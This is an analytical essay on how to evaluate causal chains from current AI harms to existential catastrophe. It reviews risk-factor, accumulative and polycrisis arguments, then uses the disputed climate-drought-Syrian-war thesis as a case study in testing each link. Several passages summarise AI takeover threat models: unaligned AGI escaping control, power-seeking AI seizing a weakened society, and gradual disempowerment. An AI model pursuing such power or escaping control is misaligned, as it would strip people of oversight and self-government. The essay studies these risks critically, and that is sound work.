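# How to evaluate long causal chains from present AI harms to catastrophe

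## What the risk-factor argument says

The risk-factor argument is the claim that harms AI already causes, such as disinformation, political division and mass surveillance, make an existential catastrophe more likely, although none of them would be one in itself. On this view, AI leaves societies angrier, worse informed or worse governed, which makes them more likely to stumble into a disaster they could otherwise have avoided. The argument does not depend on the better-known worry about AI and human survival, in which a very capable system escapes human control and kills or subjugates everyone.

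Suppose the software that chooses what people see on social media favours posts that make them angry, because angry people keep scrolling. Supporters of rival parties come to loathe each other. Their country, divided and distracted, mishandles a crisis with another great power, and the two go to war. The war turns nuclear, smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight, harvests fail around the world, and civilisation never recovers. This story runs in four steps from AI-driven media to partisan hostility, great-power war, nuclear exchange and finally existential catastrophe. No single step sounds absurd, but it is much harder to judge how much worry the four justify together, and the people who make the argument have mostly left that question open.

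### The terms

The argument takes its name from a term in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. Other writers use narrower definitions, such as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), who propose in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* to understand existential risk primarily as the risk of extinction, because most of the present debate is about that. The choice matters because several versions of the risk-factor argument end in a permanent dictatorship, which would not count as an existential catastrophe on the narrower definition.

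A direct risk is a threat that could cause an existential catastrophe by itself. Ord's list includes nuclear weapons, pandemics, runaway climate change, natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones. A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without itself being one. Ord got the idea from global health, where researchers sort ill health by disease but also ask how much of it would disappear if everybody stopped smoking, which isn't a disease but contributes to several.

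The usual example of an existential risk factor is a war between great powers. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explain that humanity would probably survive the war itself, but the war could push the countries in it to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund the invention of worse ones. They also count as a risk factor anything that weakens humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe. The definition already covers this, because a plague is more likely to become an existential catastrophe if governments handle it badly, but stating it separately gives analysts a reason to examine hospitals and parliaments as well as weapons.

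A causal chain is a sequence of states, each of which is supposed to make the next more likely, and a link is the claimed effect of one state on the next. People often express the strength of a link as a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another holds. Some invented numbers show how this works. Imagine 1,000 versions of the coming decade. A great-power war breaks out in 50 of them, and 10 of those 50 wars turn nuclear. The probability of a nuclear exchange (N) given a great-power war (W) is then

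P(N | W) = P(N and W) / P(W) = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, or 20 per cent.

Now suppose that a nuclear exchange also happens in 4 of the 950 versions without a great-power war, perhaps after a false alarm. Exchanges then occur in 14 of the 1,000 versions, or 1.4 per cent. The probability of a war given an exchange is 10/14, about 71 per cent, while the probability of an exchange given a war is 20 per cent. It is easy to confuse the two, or to forget that the 20 per cent applies only to the 50 versions with a war. A conditional probability also does not by itself show that one event caused the other, since a long arms build-up could have caused both.

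### A graph from today's AI to five kinds of catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI could lead to existential catastrophe even if nobody ever builds a system as capable as a human. They draw the possible routes as a graph. The left side shows AI that exists now or that developers have a clear path to building. The middle shows what this AI affects: relations between states, relations of states with corporations and with their own citizens, cybersecurity, and social media and the wider information ecosystem (the ways people find and share information). The right side shows the threats: nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change, stable repressive regimes, and unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with at least human-level ability in every domain. A box of general risk factors contains things that would make all of the threats worse, such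 as compromised political decision-making and resources diverted from long-term dangers.

The edges of the graph come in seven colours, one for each kind of causal relation. One colour marks the effects of an AI arms race. States that fear falling behind have a reason to skip safety precautions, which would matter most if they were building AGI, and the race also draws money and attention away from other dangers. Another marks changes in collective behaviour. False claims about vaccines spread on social media during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a public that distrusts its health authorities would do badly against a deadlier virus. A third marks surveillance, whose route to catastrophe is unusually short. AI makes it easier for a state to watch its citizens, and a regime that did so well enough to last forever would itself be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen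 link cybersecurity to the threats only indirectly, through increased tension between states.

The chain from social media to nuclear war only partly fits this graph. When discussing the information ecosystem, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen name nuclear war, along with pandemics and climate change, as a danger that a confused public could make worse. But the edges they describe from social media go to biological risk, environmental risk and the general box, while the edge they describe into nuclear risk comes from relations between states. Their concern about polarization is that legislators who refuse to compromise will fail to pass laws against large dangers. This does not explain why a country whose citizens hate each other should be more likely to fight a foreign power, so that link needs support from other sources.

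The evidence also gets weaker along the chain. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite documented disinformation campaigns and a survey that found AI surveillance in every major region of the world. For the later steps, they mostly describe what could happen or is conceivable, and they give no probabilities. They roughly rank the factors by counting links. Tension between states seems important because it bears on five of six sources of risk, while AI's effect on relations between states and citizens seems less important because it bears on only one. They call such deductions "speculative at best", and the caution is right because a count gives every link equal weight, when a single link from surveillance to permanent dictatorship could matter more than all the others.

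AI might also help humanity deal with existential risks, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say they do not aim to weigh its good effects against its bad ones. Their graph can therefore support the claim that AI raises the risk along certain routes, but it does not show whether AI raises the total risk.

### Many small harms and a trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, asks what happens when many such routes are active at once. She starts by contrasting two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI is the possibility that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, causes an abrupt, enormous event. The standard example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and gradually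 weaken society's resilience, its ability to take a shock and recover, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

The labels can mislead a little, because the accumulative story also ends suddenly. It differs from the paperclip story in its explanation of why that ending was possible. Years of smaller damage have left society too fragile to survive a shock that a healthy society would have survived. Kasirzadeh borrows her account of this process from systems analysis, the study of how parts of a connected whole affect each other. A disturbance in one part spreads to others, grows as failures reinforce one another, and pushes the system past a threshold where its behaviour changes abruptly. She concentrates on the economy, politics and the military, and on how trouble in one spreads to the others.

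She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants run people's homes and cities. Propaganda tailored to each person has made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

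Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already shaky financial markets. People riot, and governments cannot restore order because, after years of deepfakes, people trust nobody. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under unfamiliar conditions. Countries busy with their own emergencies cannot organise a common response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse permanently.

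Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario demonstrates rather well that harms can compound. It gives a reason why the same blackout would do more damage in her 2040 than in a calmer world. It is weak evidence about what will happen, and she does not offer it as a forecast. She stipulates the job losses, the concentration of wealth and the two blocs. Every added detail makes the story more vivid and this exact version less likely, though a defender can fairly answer that MISTER is one of very many ways for resilience to fail.

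Kasirzadeh takes up two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how fast Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This reply bears more on how far a collapse would spread than on whether it would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. She answers that the complexity is an advantage because it matches the real world and helps governments identify what to monitor. But a realistic model can still be impossible to check, and Kasirzadeh in effect grants this when she calls for computer simulations to validate and refine the hypothesis. She does not specify the critical thresholds, and she says that calculating how small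 risks combine is work still to be done. On likelihood, she claims only that she sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one.

### Bales's three claims

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes a similar argument but divides it into three claims that a critic could reject one at a time, called HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse.

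HARMS is the claim that AI will do damage in several distinct ways. Bales discusses seven: cyberattacks, surveillance and the inference of private facts, disinformation, weapons, accidents, falling wages or rising unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. His argument needs only enough of them to come true. He notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

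INTERACTION is the claim that these factors together do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales supports this with one general mechanism: some harms damage society's capacity to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can breed unrest and weaken the state. A run of emergencies can exhaust institutions, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people who can buy protection have less reason to fix what is going wrong. And a public flooded with falsehoods may never agree on what the problem is. This is more specific than Kasirzadeh's discussion of resilience, and easier to investigate, because each of these four effects has some historical record behind it. Some interactions could also reduce harm. Bales mentions that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation, but he sets such cases aside.

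CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three pathways. A few people, companies or states could gather extreme power and keep it. Humans could lose control by handing over too many decisions to AI systems, which might pursue poor proxies for human welfare, such as economic output. Or power-seeking AI could take over a society too weak and divided to stop it. Bales mentions the route that matters most for the chain through nuclear war only in a footnote, where a weakened society becomes more vulnerable to another disaster, such as a pandemic or a nuclear conflict. In another footnote, he concedes that he is making a weaker claim than he could have. He does not require the interactions to make the difference between catastrophe and no catastrophe, though he concentrates on cases where they make catastrophe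 much worse or more likely.

Bales compares his method to the way NASA plans a space mission: engineers list failures plausible enough to prepare for, without trying to prove that any of them will occur. He therefore says he has not shown that catastrophe is more likely than not. He leaves out AI's benefits because he wants to understand the worst scenarios, but he concedes that a full evaluation would have to ask whether those benefits prevent the harms. His argument also assumes a future in which AI grows much more capable and more widespread, no single actor dominates the world, and change stays slow enough for people to follow.

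Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen begin with harms that researchers had already documented in 2022, while Kasirzadeh's illustration and Bales's model begin with a more advanced technology. Evidence that MISTER is plausible is therefore not necessarily evidence that today's recommendation software endangers humanity. All three versions are arguments that the danger is plausible. Plausibility is a reason to look further, but none of the versions gives a probability for any chain as a whole, so the size of the danger remains unknown.

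### Newer versions and replies

Other writers have since taken up the accumulative idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as one of several risk pathways and classes it as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. Its flowchart, which is narrower than MISTER, shows AI spreading through the economy, displacing people from paid work, and leaving them unable to afford basic needs. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that a model of AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allows for too few causal mechanisms.

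Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply the argument to everyday chatbots. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and acceptable, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user likes, and the user finds it harder to consider other views of the quarrel. Li and colleagues propose the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, which holds that people who concentrate on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents tend to underestimate harms that build up over a history of use. Such harms lack a dramatic moment and are hard to measure or attribute. For example, if a person grows lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot use may be a cause of the loneliness, a response to it, or both.

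Li and colleagues use their comparison with social media to suggest what researchers should measure, and they do not claim that repeated use is harmful. They also correctly point out that difficulty in detecting a harm is not evidence of its absence, though it is not evidence that the harm exists either.

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the most direct criticism. It examines Kasirzadeh's scenario together with "gradual disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues' account of humans losing influence step by step as AI takes over work and decisions. Jedlička objects that both accounts include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that holds it back, and that the people in them are mostly passive. He argues that people have historically fought technologies that threatened them: English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked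 threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes one uniform slide towards collapse less likely.

Jedlička's charge is slightly too strong as a description of Kasirzadeh's scenario. Her diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and her citizens resist surveillance and riot. But their resistance leads to more surveillance, and the riots deepen the crisis, so Jedlička is right that hardly anything in the scenario pushes back successfully. Public opposition might instead break the chain early by forcing governments to regulate. It might also become a danger of its own, and Jedlička thinks the worst disruptions could come from social conflict over AI that people expect and fear. Either way,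 an assessment that counts only the reinforcing steps will get the risk wrong, by an amount we can't know in advance.

### What people use the argument for

Researchers who study present harms, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy, and researchers who study existential risk have tended to work separately, sometimes as open rivals. Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google to speak about its dangers, said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the harms AI does now. Under the risk-factor argument, the two groups have common ground. If disinformation makes catastrophe more likely, people who fight it are already reducing existential risk, whether or not they think of it that way. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe their paper as a bridge between the fields. Kasirzadeh goes further, calling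 for safety research to give equal attention to how social harms might compound, and for a network of bodies to monitor accumulating damage alongside central oversight of the most advanced systems.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, and that focusing on these harms instead would also help against longer-term existential risks. Part of their reasoning relies on a shared remedy rather than a causal chain. Teaching people to resist manipulation by AI-assisted scammers would also be useful against a manipulative superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues found the factual premises of the complaint about distraction poorly supported. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from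 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the rise in worry, and the extra money could also pay for work on present harms.

The risk-factor argument can justify cooperation between the fields if some of the links are real, but justifying a shift in funding requires more evidence. A foundation choosing between a project against online disinformation and better crisis communication between nuclear powers needs to know how much each would lower the probability of catastrophe, and existing versions of the argument give no figure for the disinformation project. The project might still deserve the money for its benefits to elections or public health, but that decision would not depend on the causal chain.

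## Learn from a chain that has been checked: climate, drought and the Syrian war

Research on climate change and war includes a causal chain much like those in the AI literature, and several teams have examined it link by link. The argument is that greenhouse gas emissions worsened a drought in Syria in the late 2000s, the drought drove farming families into the cities, and their arrival fed the unrest of 2011, which turned into a civil war. Security analysts call climate change a "threat multiplier", which is roughly what Ord calls a risk factor, except that the outcome here is war, not existential catastrophe. The Syrian case is useful for learning how to test such arguments because all of its supposed steps are in the past. Weather stations recorded the drought, the United Nations published estimates of how many families moved, and people in the town where the uprising took hold drew up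 a list of demands.

### The thesis and its main evidence

Barack Obama and the future King Charles both repeated the thesis in 2015. Its main scientific support was a paper published that year in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the climatologist Colin Kelley and four colleagues. Two less technical works came before it: a two-page briefing by Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell of the Center for Climate and Security, a policy institute in Washington, and an article by Peter Gleick, a specialist on water.

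Kelley's team fitted a straight line to winter rainfall from 1931 to 2009 across the Fertile Crescent, which they defined to include Syria and all or part of 14 other countries, and found a decline. They estimated how much more likely this decline had made a drought as bad as Syria's, and compared the decline with climate models, which also showed the region drying as greenhouse gases rose. They concluded that human influence on the climate had made such a drought more than twice as likely. For the later steps, they relied on existing reports that the drought had displaced as many as 1.5 million people and that their arrival had worsened unemployment and inequality on the edges of Syria's cities.

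The most thorough audit is *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, by Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017). They point out that Kelley's team divided their effort unevenly. The team used statistical modelling for the link from emissions to drought, but supported the link from migration to war with two paragraphs, journalistic sources and a quotation from one displaced farmer. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph of AI risks has the same weakness.

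### What "contributed to" can mean

Selby and colleagues ask what the thesis claims before they look at any evidence, and they find four answers in the literature: drought was the spark that finally set off the war, the primary cause, a significant contributor among several, or a contributor of unspecified weight. Kelley's paper moves between these within two pages, saying that the drought had a "catalytic effect", that it may have been a primary or a substantial factor, and that it is "implicated" in the war.

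The same thing happened when the scientists spoke to the public. Cane, Seager and colleagues (2015), the same five people as Kelley's team, repeated in *Fortune* their view that nobody can know whether the drought was a primary or substantial factor. But in Scientific American's *Climate Change Hastened Syria's Civil War*, Richard Seager called a drought made worse by climate change "one important factor that initiated the social unraveling". Readers of the two articles could form quite different ideas of how much the climate mattered.

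A critic can attack the three stronger claims with evidence. For example, drought was not the spark if the unrest began for unrelated reasons, and it was not the primary cause if something else made far more people move. But the claim that drought contributed to some unspecified extent is compatible with all such findings, because it sets no minimum size. Even if a historian showed that subsidy cuts drove out nine migrants for every one who left because of the drought, the drought would still have contributed. Only proof that it had exactly zero effect could refute the claim, and no historical record could supply that. Most versions of the AI argument currently make a claim of this kind.

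Selby and colleagues respond by moving the burden of proof. They ask whether clear and reliable evidence supports each link, and whether the effect was as large as the thesis's proponents say. This makes the thesis testable, but as Selby and colleagues acknowledge, showing that the case for a link is poor doesn't show that the link is absent.

Ide's review of the whole dispute, *Climate War in the Middle East?* (2018), adds that the problem of refutation applies only to studies of a single case. Someone who compares many droughts, some followed by war and some not, can estimate how much difference drought usually makes. That wouldn't rule out a very small effect, but it would set an upper limit on the effect's size, which is often enough to make a decision.

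### Rain by region and year

The drought was real and, in places, extreme. In the winter of 2007/08, Qamishli in the northeast received 25 per cent of its average rainfall and Deir ez-Zor 12 per cent, the lowest on record at both stations. The three winters from 2006/07 to 2008/09 were also the driest three in a row on record, both there and across the Fertile Crescent. Selby and colleagues agree with Kelley's team up to this point.

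They disagree about where the drought struck and how long it lasted. Femia and Werrell described a drought lasting from 2006 to 2011, but rainfall in 2009/10 was close to average in Deir ez-Zor and above average in Qamishli. Most of western Syria, including Aleppo, Homs and Damascus, had more rain than usual over the three dry winters. Dara'a, the southern town where mass protest took hold, had close to normal rainfall, although Gleick and the Washington briefing had both described it as especially hard hit. None of the three works supporting the thesis had presented rainfall data for Syria alone.

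The link between the drought and emissions depends on the long-term drying trend. Of the 25 weather stations in Kelley's data, only five showed a statistically significant decline in rainfall, even by a lenient standard, and only one of those is in Syria. If the series stops in 1998, chance alone would produce a regional decline as strong as the one observed about 27 per cent of the time. Selby and colleagues conclude that the record shows large natural swings and one unusually dry decade, from 1999 to 2008, but no steady drying. This is a good objection to a straight-line trend but a weaker one to the idea of human influence, since an effect of rising emissions might well appear only in the latest decades.

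They also object to the step from droughts in general to this particular drought. If warming had doubled the frequency of severe droughts, about half of those that now occur would have occurred anyway, and we cannot tell from the rainfall record whether Syria's was among them. Ide is less critical of Kelley's team on the trend, which several other recent studies seem to support. He considers the link from climate change to the drought plausible but unproven, and asks for a more thorough analysis of this drought.

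### How many people moved, and why

The figure of 1.5 million displaced people comes from a single source, a short humanitarian news item quoting one Syrian official. Selby and colleagues suspect he meant people affected by the drought, whom the UN put at 1.3 million. In 2009 the UN, using Syrian government figures, estimated that 40,000 to 60,000 families had migrated because of the drought. Even this may overstate the effect, because people were already leaving the countryside at a rate of about 135,000 a year between 2000 and 2005. Kelley's team had implied that drought migrants accounted for around half the growth in Syria's cities from 2003 to 2010. Selby and colleagues put the share at 4 to 12 per cent, and stress that this is a rough estimate. The arrival of some 1.5 million refugees from Iraq contributed far more to urban growth.

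Ide criticizes both sides. He agrees that nothing supports the figure of 1.5 million, and notes that Kelley's team did not concede this in their reply but cited a UN document for a figure of 300,000 displaced families, which the document does not contain. He also thinks Selby and colleagues make the migration look smaller than it was. He converts 40,000 to 65,000 families into between 332,000 and 539,000 people, and says more may have left before the war began. His lower figure is a little high because it assumes more than eight people per family. With the smaller families he allows for elsewhere in the review, the range would start near 220,000. Several hundred thousand people is still a lot for poor city outskirts to absorb.

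Farmers also had reasons other than drought to leave. Bashar al-Assad's government was dismantling Syria's state-run economy, and much of the harm fell on farmers. In May 2008 it removed fuel subsidies, and the price of fuel rose by 342 per cent overnight, which was disastrous for anyone pumping water with a diesel engine. A year later it removed fertiliser subsidies, and prices rose by 200 to 450 per cent. A 2007 law let landowners evict tenants immediately, a 2008 decree restricted land sales across the northeastern province of Hasakah, and a late frost damaged the 2008 wheat crop. Kelley's team covered the economic reforms in two short sentences. Selby and colleagues argue that the loss of subsidies must have hurt Hasakah's farmers more than the lack of rain, because most of the province's wheat was irrigated. Ide reports that most studies still treat the drought as a significant cause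 of lost livelihoods that made the other pressures worse.

Satellite images have since provided evidence that neither side had in 2017. Eklund, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Societal drought vulnerability and the Syrian climate-conflict nexus*, found that croplands recovered quickly after the drought and that the evidence did not support claims of an agricultural collapse. Von Der Kammer, Dinc and Eklund (2024), in *Enhancing drought resilience in conflict settings*, estimate that 50 per cent of cropland lay fallow in 2008, 25 per cent in 2009 and 10 per cent in 2010, compared with a median of 21 per cent.

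The jump in 2008 suggests that lack of rain hurt farming more than Selby and colleagues allowed, because the fuel subsidy ended only in May, late in the season for winter wheat. But by 2010, with both subsidies gone, less land lay fallow than in a typical year, which does not look like the aftermath of a collapse from any cause. According to *The role of drought in Syrian war was exaggerated* (2022), a news report on the satellite study, the absence of large-scale abandonment suggests that the migrants went home. That inference is weaker than the measurement, because a satellite can show that somebody is farming a field but not who. Relatives or neighbours may have worked the land of families who stayed away. Dinc and Eklund (2023), who surveyed 82 farmers and conducted 16 interviews, also found less abandonment during the drought than the climate-conflict literature had described.

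### Who protested, and about what

Even if the drought had displaced a million people, the thesis would hold only if they had helped cause the uprising. Selby and colleagues found no evidence in the literature that migrants from the northeast played a significant part in the early demonstrations, and found some evidence that they did not.

In 32 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan, all of whom had worked in agriculture, only one person said that northeastern migrants had been involved in the early unrest. Others from the Dara'a area remembered that the migrants worked, kept out of politics and left when the trouble started. The early protests also show little sign of a link to drought or migration. The first demonstration of 2011, in Damascus on 17 February, followed a police officer's assault on a shopkeeper's son. In March, notables in Dara'a presented 13 demands to the president's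 envoy, including the removal of local officials, greater political freedom, the return of women teachers dismissed for wearing the face veil, and cheaper fuel. Three of the demands concerned grievances over the economic reforms, and none concerned drought or migrants.

Gleick dismissed the interviews as scientifically invalid because there were so few. Ide rightly rejects this, since interviews can reveal motives and sequences of events that statistics miss. But refugees in Jordan are a poor guide to what happened in Homs or Aleppo, and people can forget or misjudge what strangers in their town were doing. Ide also cites two fieldwork studies with contrary findings. One identifies the collapse of the rural economy as a trigger of the uprising in tribal areas, and the other includes the government's failure to respond to the rural crisis among the triggers.

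Migrants could also have contributed to the unrest without protesting themselves. By competing for jobs and crowding the schools, they may have angered longer-settled residents, who may then have demonstrated about the police. Selby and colleagues think the slogans would have reflected such resentment. Ide considers this route possible but almost unstudied, which seems the fairer judgment. The thesis is therefore weakest at the link from hardship to war.

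### What remained after the replies

Kelley's team replied that they had only ever called climate one of many contributing factors, and that nothing in the critique refuted this. Gleick accused Selby and colleagues of attacking a straw man, the claim that climate change "caused" the unrest. Geographical Imaginations' *Climate change and the war in the Syria* reproduces both replies along with the critics' rejoinder. Werrell and Femia (2017), in *The climate factor in Syrian instability*, similarly defended the thesis as a claim about probability. These answers are correct as far as they go, but they rely on a weaker claim that no single case can refute. That claim is not enough to support a politician who says that drought was a major reason for the war.

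The political scientist Cullen Hendrix, who was broadly sympathetic to both camps, wrote the most useful reply, *A comment on "Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited"* (2017). He found the evidence for a climate signal in the drought convincing, but the evidence that drought caused the war very thin. He observed that the same drought struck Jordan, Lebanon and Cyprus, where no widespread violence followed. Drought alone was therefore not enough to cause war. The comparison doesn't settle whether drought made war more likely in a country that already had a repressive government and a badly managed countryside. Bales similarly expects AI harms to do their worst damage in combination.

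In their rejoinder, Selby and colleagues said that they did not doubt climate change would affect conflict somewhere, and that they would find it incredible if it had no significant effect. By then the two sides disagreed mainly about Syria and about how strongly scientists should speak when the evidence is weak.

Later work has moved further towards the critics. *The Drought-Migration-Conflict Nexus*, a United Nations University brief by von der Kammer, Dinc and Eklund (2025), combines weather data, satellite images and fieldwork with Syrian farmers in Türkiye. According to the brief, migration was a common way of coping before the war, even in years without drought, and became forced and lasting only after the fighting began. The university's press release, *UN University Report Challenges Climate Change as Sole Trigger* (2025), adds that about 90 per cent of cultivable land was in use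 in 2010, and that 19 per cent of cropland fell out of use between 2001 and 2016. The second figure includes five years of war, so it reveals little about the period before.

The press release calls the climate-war narrative "debunked", which is true of the version in which drought alone led to war, but hardly any researcher had defended that version. The new evidence against the weaker claim, that drought made things somewhat worse, is substantial on migration but still thin on the uprising. Much of it comes from one group around Lina Eklund at Lund University, so the separate publications don't independently confirm each other. Eklund is more cautious than the press release. In *Drylands as frontlines of adaptation*, Eklund (2026) reviews the chain link by link and calls the evidence for its main claims inconclusive.

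### Eleven experts on the average effect

Arguments over one country cannot establish how much climate affects conflict in general, and hundreds of papers on that broader question had produced contradictory results. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) instead used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgments from specialists. They invited 12 of about 65 candidates, deliberately including people who had publicly disagreed with one another, and 11 accepted. They interviewed each expert individually for six to eight hours, asking about extreme possibilities before best guesses and having the expert explain how he or she might be wrong. The experts then met for two days and could revise their numbers afterward, but they made only modest changes.

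The experts considered only organised armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ran from 3 to 20 per cent, and every expert's range included 10 per cent. Mach and colleagues define risk as probability multiplied by consequences, so a war that drought merely prolonged also counts. The estimates are therefore not the share of civil wars that would not have happened in a steadier climate.

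The experts also estimated, on average, that climate had substantially raised the risk of conflict, meaning with severe and widespread effects, in 5 per cent of conflicts to date. They put the probability of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13 per cent in a world about 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, and at 26 per cent in one about 4°C warmer. They disagreed more as the warming increased, with individual estimates ranging from 0 to 15 per cent for the past and from 10 to 50 per cent for the 4°C world. Both future estimates assume societies as rich and as well governed as today's, which simplifies the question but leaves out how societies might develop or adapt.

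The 26 per cent figure is the experts' probability that the increase in war will be substantial, not a forecast that war will become 26 per cent more common. Two of the eleven, Hendrix and John O'Loughlin, warned against a similar misreading in *In Search of Consensus on Climate-Conflict Links*. They also acknowledged that the result depends heavily on which experts took part, and that the group lacked experts from the Global South. The estimates are careful summaries of what these specialists believed after reading the same literature, and add no new observations of war.

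The structure of the answers may be more useful for other chains than the headline numbers. Each expert chose the six most influential drivers of conflict from a list of 16, and then judged how often climate had acted through each one. Mach and colleagues calculated two measures from these judgments:

climate sensitivity = (I + D) / T

increase–decrease ratio = I / (I + D)

Here I is the probability that climate raised conflict risk through the driver, D is the probability that climate lowered it, and T is the total, including cases where climate made a negligible difference. Suppose an expert thinks that climate, acting through economic shocks, raised the risk in 30 per cent of the relevant conflicts, lowered it in 10 per cent and made a negligible difference in the rest. The sensitivity is then 0.4 and the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that climate raised and lowered the risk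 equally often.

The experts judged four drivers of conflict to be most influential: low socioeconomic development, weak states, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence. They considered all four relatively insensitive to climate. The drivers they considered most sensitive to climate, economic shocks and dependence on natural resources, ranked much lower as causes of conflict. Climate's effects through these drivers were also less consistent in direction. A water shortage, for instance, can lead neighbours to fight over water or to agree on how to share it.

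This pattern can undermine a chain even when both of its links are real. Climate clearly affects harvests, and economic shocks can contribute to war, but climate may add little to the risk of war by this route because war has other, larger causes. The AI chain through partisan hostility could have the same problem. Social media might strongly affect how much voters dislike each other, while the decision to fight another great power might depend mostly on alliances, military balances and the judgment of a few leaders. If so, good evidence that social media increases hostility would be only weak evidence that it endangers humanity. The study doesn't show whether this is so, because it covered neither AI nor wars between states.

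The experts estimated a 67 per cent probability that large investments against the known drivers of conflict could have reduced the climate-related part of the risk in past conflicts. They estimated a 57 per cent probability that such investments could do so in a 4°C world. A government can therefore weaken a chain by acting on its middle links, which may be easier than removing the first cause.

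### One case and the average

Darfur, in western Sudan, was a famous example of a climate war before Syria, and that account was also disputed. In 2007 Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, said the conflict there had begun as an ecological crisis arising partly from climate change. According to Selby and colleagues, critics later found that the war of 2003 to 2005 neither coincided with a drought nor directly followed one, that no solid evidence tied the region's earlier drying to greenhouse gases, and that the fighting was essentially a counter-insurgency campaign. Ide adds that average rainfall across Darfur was high before the war, but some areas were parched while others were well watered, and that contrast may have sharpened grievances.

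These two cases don't show that climate has no effect on war. In a blog post, *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War*, Hendrix gives the example of his grandfather, who smoked until he was 21, worked for most of his life among toxic chemicals in a lumber plant, and died of lung cancer. Smoking probably wasn't the main cause of his death, but that isn't evidence that smoking is harmless, because the case against smoking comes from data on large numbers of people. The evidence on climate and conflict is likewise stronger across hundreds of cases than in any one of them. Journalists chose Syria and Darfur because they seemed to fit the story that climate causes war, so the two aren't a fair sample for judging climate's average effect on war.

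Even if drought raises the average probability of civil war across many countries, it may have made no difference in Syria. The large studies also have sampling problems. Hendrix found that Tanzania, where conflict killed 61 people between 1989 and 2015, received almost as much attention in a leading peace research journal as Somalia, where the toll was almost 700 times higher. And a correlation across countries may exist partly because conflict worsens the effects of drought. Eklund notes that 73 per cent of recorded conflict events between 2019 and 2023 took place in drylands, which cover a little over 40 per cent of the world's land. But researchers agree more firmly that war makes people vulnerable to drought than that drought leads to war. Eklund concludes that evidence for a direct effect of climate on conflict remains weak, and that political and economic conditions matter more.

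The lack of support for the popular thesis about Syria is therefore little evidence about whether AI-driven media could contribute to a war. Defenders of the climate chain can appeal to an average, but defenders of the AI chain cannot simply do the same. Researchers can compare many countries where social media spread at different times, and there have been enough wars to study statistically. But there have been few wars between great powers, and no nuclear exchange or existential catastrophe from which to calculate an average.

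## Write the chain down so that it can be tested

"AI erodes trust, which makes war more likely" is easy to agree with but almost impossible to check, because it doesn't specify which AI, whose trust or which war. Its defenders can answer any contrary finding by saying they meant something else. The claim that drought "contributed to" the Syrian war had the same problem, and Selby and colleagues found versions of it in four different strengths. A testable chain describes each step as a state that somebody could observe, with a threshold (how much counts), a place, a period and a comparison (what would happen otherwise).

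### From a slogan to a claim

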